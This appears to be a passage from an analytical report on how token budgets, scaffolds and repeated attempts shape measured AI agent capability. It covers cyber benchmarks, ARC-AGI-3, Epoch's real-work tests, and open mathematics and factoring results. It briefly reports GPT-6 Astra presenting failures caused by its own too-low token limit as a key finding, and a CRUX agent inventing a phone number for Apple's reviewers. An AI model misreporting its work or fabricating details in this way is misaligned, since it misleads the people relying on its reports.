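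The lower bound depends on each action revealing no more than the one before. Suppose the agent can only test the 100 changes one at a time. The first test yields 0.08 bits on average, so the formula gives a minimum of 82 tests. The real average is about 50, because each failure leaves fewer candidates and makes the next test more informative.

The experiments are also very small. In one, a language model estimated the slope of a straight line from noisy measurements. In the other, search programs coloured networks of 8 to 15 points so that no two linked points had the same colour. The prediction for the colouring experiment equalled the number of points in every setting, and no search can colour a network in fewer steps than it has points. Lutati also concludes that if approximating a problem closely enough is NP-hard, the information required is infinite and no budget would suffice. This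 confuses hard problems with impossible ones, because a computer with enough time can solve any finite instance of such a problem by trying every possibility.

Even a corrected formula would need a list of possible solutions and an estimate of how much each action will reveal. Both are available for a bug hunt but not for most open research problems. For now, measuring success at several budgets is a better guide.

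### Capability curves

*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. A *capability curve* plots success against the amount of test-time compute or other effort allowed. A benchmark score is normally one point on such a curve, at the budget the testers chose. If the curve is still rising at that point, the score is a lower bound on what the system can do.

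The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured these curves in 2026. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March, describes how AISI and the security company Irregular ran older and newer models on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, 10 to 50 times the usual limits for recent models. No model can take in 50 million tokens at once, so software summarised the earlier part of each AISI run, a technique called *compaction*.

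About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate across the tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would need more than 600 million tokens to reach 50%.

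The runs were fairly cheap, costing AISI about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit and never more than $60. Most of the cost of measuring a curve comes from running many tasks several times each.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended this to other fields. They used the same simple scaffold for every run, ran each task five times with feedback and five times without, and compared each benchmark's usual budget with a larger one.

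| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (difficult medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

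The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of 11 points either way. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget was tiny, but the curve was still flat almost from the start. The next section examines tasks like this.

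One explanation for the pattern is that extra tokens help when an agent can use them to check its work and recover from mistakes. An agent can run a program or test an exploit to see whether it works, but it can't follow up with a patient to see whether its medical advice helped.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of an AI research agent with one to eight subagents working for up to 72 hours. The formula may help in choosing between more subagents and more hours. But it assumes that performance approaches 100% as either number grows without limit, so extending the curve beyond the tested budgets cannot show that enough effort would solve a task.

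### Time horizons

AISI also measured how the budget affects an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, and the agent may be much faster or slower. To estimate the horizon, testers run an agent on tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its success rate, and find the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. METR usually uses 50%, while AISI's later study used 80% and considered only hacking tasks.

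The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. With 20 times as many tokens, the best models could do a day's work on this kind of task, though the results at the smaller budget suggested that they could not do so reliably.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had previously estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit understates their abilities more than those of older models.

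The high-budget figures are less reliable than the low-budget ones. According to an AISI report quoted by METR, AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because agents succeeded too often without it for a horizon to be calculated. METR also warns against using one long run to estimate performance at several budgets, because an agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens may plan differently from one that has 50 million, as a person would with a day rather than a week.

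A fixed budget is particularly unfair to long tasks. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to succeed. The relationship was a power law:

tokens ≈ constant × (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if a = 1, and about five times as many if a = 0.7. With a fixed budget, an agent therefore runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

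AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. This is useful only as a very rough guide, because the figures rise much faster than the power law allows. With a = 1, an hour-long task should take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not 1,000 times.

The comparison also leaves out unsolved tasks, because a task has a minimum number of tokens only if some agent has solved it. This gap matters for claims about what agents cannot do. The power law can suggest how large a budget a serious attempt at a 20-hour task needs, but it cannot show that the attempt will succeed. AISI has tested the power law only on hacking and software, and results varied widely around the trend.

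### One long run or several short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens can cover one long run or ten runs of a million. Irregular's *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, helps with this choice. When the token limit per run is very low, almost every run fails, so the cost per success is high. Raising the limit lowers it at first because more runs have time to finish, but eventually it rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both observed this pattern on their difficult tasks. The most efficient way to get one success is often to stop each run near the limit where the cost per success is lowest and start again, although a higher limit may be necessary to discover everything an agent can do.

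McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short runs with one long run at the full budget for each benchmark. If one success in ten was enough, the short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. The gain was 28.3 points on HealthBench and 18.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 2.8 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that require many steps with tools, a short run may end before it makes progress, so splitting the budget helped only when the budget was close to the maximum. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, ten short runs did worse than one long run on FrontierMath.

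Other tests favour restarting. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which coding agents worked in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. They improved faster than repeated independent sampling at first, but fell behind as the sessions grew longer. An accumulated history can make an agent behave worse, for example by leading it to stop too early. The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on the task and the model, and failure with one division does not rule out success with another.

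### The same model in two scaffolds

The scaffold is fixed in the curves above, but results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how much it can matter. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to play to work out how each game behaves and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1% when the organisation ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people, so a score of 50% does not mean that the agent solved half of the games.

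By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a more detailed comparison for an earlier model, released in September. Each entry shows the score and the cost of the test. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

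| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapted scaffold scored higher and cost less at every setting. With no reasoning effort, it beat the standard scaffold at maximum effort by 34 points. Cost is also a poor measure of effort here, because the standard scaffold's best result was its cheapest. A plot of its score against cost would make it look as if spending more made the model worse.

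The difference comes from what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn using only its past moves and brief notes. When the record became too long, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

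OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings that customers use. ARC Prize replied that a standard scaffold keeps comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reports. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and the adapted scores, which is the right solution. The standard score shows how well a model plays when it has to rely on its own notes, and the adapted score shows whether it can play the games at all.

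Changes to the scaffold explain only part of the progress since March. If the standard scaffold stayed much the same, the rise from under 1% to 70.3% came from newer models, and the last 30 points came from adapting the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol was still far from a perfect score on the public games after OpenAI fixed its memory. Both better models and a better scaffold were necessary, and nobody could have told from the launch scores in March how much of the failure was due to the models and how much to the scaffold.

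### What two large projects cost

Benchmarks rarely include tasks that cost thousands of dollars to attempt, so evidence about those tasks comes mostly from single projects. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. This cost about $20,000 in model use, according to Kapoor and colleagues. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed many standard tests, but users complained that it could not compile a simple "hello world" program without extra configuration. Whether the project succeeded depends on whether the goal was to compile Linux or to produce a compiler that people could easily use.

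Kapoor and colleagues belong to a project called CRUX, which tests agents on long, realistic tasks. For its first experiment, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes, at a cost of about $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent checked on it every five minutes until then, which brought the total cost to about $1,000.

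Checking every five minutes for ten days takes 2,880 checks, so each one cost about 34 cents on average. At that price, hourly checks would have cost about $80. Most of the reported cost therefore came from the wasteful five-minute setting and is a poor measure of how hard the task was.

However, the $1,000 leaves out some of the human effort. The team spent about eight hours and another $50 setting up the agent, and did two practice runs without submitting anything to Apple. During the real run, the agent could not find the login details it had been given, and a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which nobody noticed at the time. METR recommends counting everything spent on an attempt, including any experiments it requires, and for a first attempt the human hours may matter more than the tokens. A spammer who wanted to publish a thousand apps would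 have to do the set-up only once.

Kapoor and colleagues ran the full task once, and that successful run cost $1,000. Irregular's cost per success also includes the money spent on failed runs, and a single run gives almost no information about how often runs would fail.

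## Tasks that stay hard after serious effort

With extra effort, agents passed Apple's review process and completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but on some tasks more effort has helped very little. Testers have used capable models, large budgets and repeated attempts on these tasks, and the results are still poor or unreliable.

One sign that a task stays hard after serious effort is that success stops rising as the token budget grows. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. Below the minimum, a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. The clearest case of levelling off is HealthBench, the set of difficult medical conversations, where every model's score stopped rising within the usual budget.

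### What a flat curve shows

A capability curve describes one model in one scaffold. If it is flat, more tokens will probably not help that agent, but a different agent may still do much better.

Agents have improved on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and web design. When the benchmark came out, human judges rated the best agent's work as at least as good as a paid professional's on only 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The new models also had stronger scaffolds, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from the models. Progress on games can be even faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy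 game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

Waiting for the next model does not always help. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Real work at a research group

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

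A score of 65% is still a failure, because somebody has to find and fix everything that is wrong. It also does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements first. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

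The next round, in November, included newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference gains little from a larger budget, because it will not recognize what needs improving. A scaffold that forced it to revise or brought in an outside critic might get better results.

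AI can do some of Epoch's work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once a model can do them, the remaining ones are bound to look hard.

Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho does not treat the failures as permanent either. In February, he tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he gave AI a 5% chance of analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article about it before 2027, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

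Another Epoch test, InnovationEval, asks whether agents can discover a new way of training models. The target was the improvement achieved by a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that described it. Their best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

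Judging research ideas is also hard for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points on a test this small, so 60% is only weak evidence of skill. Newer models did no better when Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Astra scored below chance, and two other new models scored near chance. But if people match the labels only about three-quarters of the time, the right answer is often debatable, which limits how high any model could score.

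### Easy questions, asked many times

In these examples, the models' work was not good enough. On easier tasks, their work is usually fine, but they fail now and then. Simple errors have become rare but have not disappeared, although Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the newest models "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. It included only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original that at least three out of four people had answered correctly, and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill.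 Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used the six answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. For the top five, the estimate averaged 85.8% of groups. The table shows four of the 18 models.

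| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Some of the drop in the last column is arithmetic. A model that was right 97.8% of the time, with independent answers, would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. Its first three scores are nearly the same because it gets almost every question either always right or always wrong, so asking it again is almost useless. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. On average across the 18 models,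 about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only some of the time.

The results do not show that models are less dependable than people. Using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right. That is below the top models' success rate on a single try, but nobody asked the people to answer 16 times. If a person's errors were independent, a 90.8% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row about 21% of the time. The scoring also counts refusals as failures, and without them Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% in the last column.

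### One success and dependable success

The same agent can be good enough for one user and useless to another, depending on how much an occasional error matters. A mathematician who wants a proof needs only one successful attempt, and the proof checker Lean can identify it among any number of failures. A company that lets an agent answer its customers needs nearly every answer to be right, because there is usually nothing to catch the wrong ones.

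Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability r, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

rⁿ.

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete a 1,000-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

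Now suppose the agent checks each step and repeats it if the check finds an error. The check catches 95% of errors and never rejects correct work. Out of 10,000 first attempts, 9,900 are right and 100 are wrong. The check catches 95 of the wrong ones and misses five, so about one accepted step in 2,000 is wrong. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 95%. The agent repeats fewer than 1% of its steps, so most of the extra work is checking.

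This works only if the agent can get the step right on another try. Suppose instead that half of the errors recur, so the agent always gets 0.5% of the steps wrong and makes random errors on another 0.5%. On a step it always gets wrong, the agent repeats the mistake until it gives up or the check misses the mistake, and the task fails in both cases.

| Steps in the task | No checking | Checking, random errors only | Checking, half of the errors recur |
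|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 60% | 0.5% |

For the tasks in the last column, a better check would hardly help the agent finish. It would still be useful, because an agent that detects it is stuck can ask a person for help instead of handing over a wrong result.

In real tasks, some errors do no harm, and an agent may notice an early mistake much later and fix it. The calculation still explains how an agent can be nearly perfect on short tasks and unreliable on long ones, and why error correction can matter more than a small improvement in accuracy. If the agent doesn't check its work, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step would increase the chance of completing 100 steps only from 37% to 61%.

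### Why some tasks stay hard

Weak perception is the best-supported explanation for the errors in Humanity's First Exam. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, classified the errors by cause, and Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause in 84% of cases when it repeated the classification. Image errors are common partly because 58% of the questions include an image. But a model that has misread a picture can also reason about it for a long time and still get the wrong answer, and more reasoning helped much less with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for getting whole groups right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

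The models had no tools, so an agent that could crop and enlarge the image might do better. Models also have trouble choosing between two written research proposals, which weak perception can't explain.

AISI's explanation for the HealthBench result is that extra computation helps little when an agent cannot check its work. This also fits the TASTE results, since no program can determine which proposal is better. But being able to check work is not enough. The agents in InnovationEval could run experiments to measure their progress, and they still achieved only 15% of the gains. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 research papers, almost all on subjects where running code could test the results. The agents were good at finding mistakes when they ran the code, and in the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents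 publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But they produced few new ideas, which checking alone cannot provide.

Some tasks depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it to design a graphic. It produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The designer presumably already knew what Epoch's editors like, so Fable's result could reflect missing knowledge or poor judgement. It would be fairer to compare Fable with an outside designer given the same examples. In the November round, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of the employee standard, which suggests that inside knowledge accounts for part of the gap.

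One reason the usual remedies fail is that errors recur, and different models can make the same error. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together produced only 11. A second model would be a poor checker for that variant. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Experience does not seem to correct errors reliably either. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to.

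There is little evidence for a simple rule that predicts which tasks will stay hard. A researcher had GPT-5.4 grade METR's software tasks on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent can easily check its score, whether the task resembles common training tasks, and whether known methods are enough to solve it. The researcher then compared these grades with how much better or worse four models had done on each task than its length predicted. Almost none of the properties showed a clear relationship. The three that the researcher had named in advance as most promising all had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what was expected. Only whether known methods were enough was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of the measures.

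The grades may have been inaccurate, and the test could not provide much evidence about how the lack of a checker affects agents, because a computer can grade nearly all of METR's tasks. The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that several causes overlap in ways that a list of yes-or-no properties cannot capture.

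## Tasks nobody has tried, and what can be predicted about them

Epoch AI's office tasks and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects produced failures that people could study. Many other tasks are untried, meaning that nobody has given them to an AI system and checked the outcome. However, there is no sharp line between tried and untried tasks.

| Degree of attempt | What it involves | Example |
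|---|---|---|
| Never run | Nobody has given the task to an AI system | Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem on consumer subscriptions, as far as anyone has reported |
| One prompt | Someone pastes in the task and waits | The engineer Neel Somani's 15-minute test of ChatGPT on an open mathematics problem |
| Tuned agent with a real budget | Someone adjusts the prompts and tools and pays for long runs | Anthropic's $100,000 search for weaknesses in cryptography |
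| Sustained project | A team organises many agents for days or weeks and fixes what goes wrong | OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem |

Somani came back to find a full solution, which he then formalized, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" (Willison, 2026). OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

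A success at any of these levels shows that the system can do the task. A failure after one prompt shows very little if the task obviously needs weeks of work, so it is fair to keep calling the task untried. Whether a task counts as untried therefore depends on a guess about how much effort it needs.

### Untried by AI and untried by anyone

People do many of the tasks that AI has not tried, so ways of doing them exist. *If AGI Means Everything People Do*, an early 2025 essay on everyday jobs, gives the example of a support specialist at a software company, who has to keep up with new bugs and decide when to ask a colleague for help.

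People have tried other tasks and failed. For example, Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have been unable to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. Their failure is some evidence that the problems are difficult, though people may have worked on a problem less than the time it has gone unsolved suggests. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

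If neither people nor AI systems have tried a task, there are no past failures to help us judge how hard it is. For example, a conjecture somebody wrote down this morning might take five minutes or a century to settle.

### Why tasks go untried

The reason that nobody has tried a task sometimes gives a hint about what the first serious attempt would find.

| Reason | Example | What to expect from a serious attempt |
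|---|---|---|
| No checker | Writing an article that a law review would publish | Judges may disagree about whether it succeeded |
| Cost | Turning $100,000 into $1 million of profit, a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI | Hard to say, since an expensive task need not be a difficult one |
| No access | Customer support that needs a company's private records | Possibly routine work, once the agent has the records |
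| Legal or safety limits | Attacking a working power grid | Only simulations, which may leave out what makes the real task difficult |
| Little interest | An obscure problem on a long list | Possibly a quick success |
| A belief that the task is impossible | A conjecture with a forbidding reputation | Failure if the belief rests on a proof, but perhaps not if it rests on reputation |

Objections from professionals can also keep a task from being tried. A committee of mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, TechSpot reports. OpenAI refused. If it had agreed, it would not have tried its strongest model on many problems, for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

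Benchmarks do not fill these gaps, because their designers need tasks that are easy to specify and grade. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark question as text-only, with an easily graded answer that an expert can find within several hours. One person can write such questions, and a computer can grade thousands of answers consistently. Grading a business plan requires a panel of judges or running the business for a year.

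Epoch staff left out just one ingredient, by using pictures, and quickly found a task that models did badly. They laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. For written work that is hard to grade, the newsletter suggests using institutions where people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews and short-story contests. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'.

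The essay on everyday jobs points out that developers can train models most easily on tasks where success is easy to measure. Such tasks are also easier to include in benchmarks, so models tend to be good at benchmark tasks.

### Four thousand mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

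The success rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the share of the 372 problems that OpenAI reported as fully solved (63%) and the share with a complete Lean proof (42%), which lead to these figures:

| Success condition | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
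| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which hardly changes the rates.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the whole run, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. Failures may have cost more, because a model that finds no proof can keep going until its budget runs out.

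A single prompt was enough to solve many problems that mathematicians had left open. The 9% success rate is not an estimate for open problems in general, because it depends on which 4,000 problems were chosen. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the drop could easily come from a harder set of problems.

The run also provides little information about the 3,600 or so problems without a result. If most of them also received one prompt, they have now been tried, but only barely. A second prompt or a larger budget might solve some of them.

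A problem's importance was a poor guide to its difficulty for the model. Leech and colleagues count 90 solved problems among the top 500 in an AI-generated ranking of problems in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, and the success rate is higher still if OpenAI did not try all 500. This comparison calls for some caution because OpenAI did not treat every problem equally. Its result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, did not come from the standard procedure.

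Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The figure of 4,000 problems partly addresses the complaint about failures. Marcus's stronger point is that we cannot tell from the results alone whether the system is a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers. The 9% figure is therefore not a sound basis for predicting success in, say, law.

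### A factoring record that stood for six years

The security of an RSA key, a common kind of encryption key, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. Researchers measure progress on a public list of such numbers, the RSA challenge. The record had been 829 binary digits (bits) since 2020.

The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the computation used idle machines.

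The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, factors a number N in roughly

e^(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. By this estimate, 896 bits take about seven times as much work as 829 bits. This is a modest increase over six years in which computer hardware improved a great deal, so the record could probably have fallen earlier if somebody had put in the effort. The agents made that effort cheaper by doing much of the programming.

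AI's share of the credit is harder to judge. People chose the target and found the idle machines, and nobody has reported a comparable project without agents. The task also suited agents unusually well, because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying two numbers. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. Factoring such a key would take about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit key, according to the same formula, which would be expensive but possible for a large data centre.

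### Failures that nobody reports

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. Willison took this to be the cost of each solution, and pointed out that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500. If so, and if each failure cost as much as a success, the ten results cost $1 million in total, or $100,000 each, which is fifty times the $2,000 figure. The rumour may be false, but the cost per result depends on how many problems OpenAI tried.

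The record of AI work on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems has the same gap. Erdős left more than a thousand, which Thomas Bloom's website lists as open or solved. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash after some OpenAI researchers said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had made breakthroughs on these problems. GPT-5 had in fact found published solutions to problems that the website listed as open only because Bloom did not know of a solution.

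By January 2026, several math problems had moved from open to solved with some credit to AI, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems*. AI systems had made progress on their own in some cases and helped by finding earlier research in others. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". Calculating a success rate would require the size of the collection and the number of attempts.

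A list of successes leaves out the failed attempts, so it cannot show how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems people give it. If volunteers give it 100 problems one month and 1,000 the next, the number of solutions will rise from about one to about ten, although the model has not improved.

A few projects have reported how many problems they tried. Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a Gemini system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They resolved 13, finding apparently new solutions to five and existing solutions to eight. OpenAI attempted all ten questions in First Proof, a set drawn from mathematicians' unpublished research. It thought at least five of its answers were probably correct and withdrew its earlier confidence in a sixth (OpenAI, *First Proof submissions*, 2026).

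| Problems | Number tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5, probably | 50% |
| Erdős problems, DeepMind | 700 | 5 new solutions | 0.7% |
| Ten advances, August 2026 | 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
| October 2026 release | About 4,000 | 372, including partial progress | 9.3% |

These rates do not form a trend, because the models, the problems and the amount of human help all differ.

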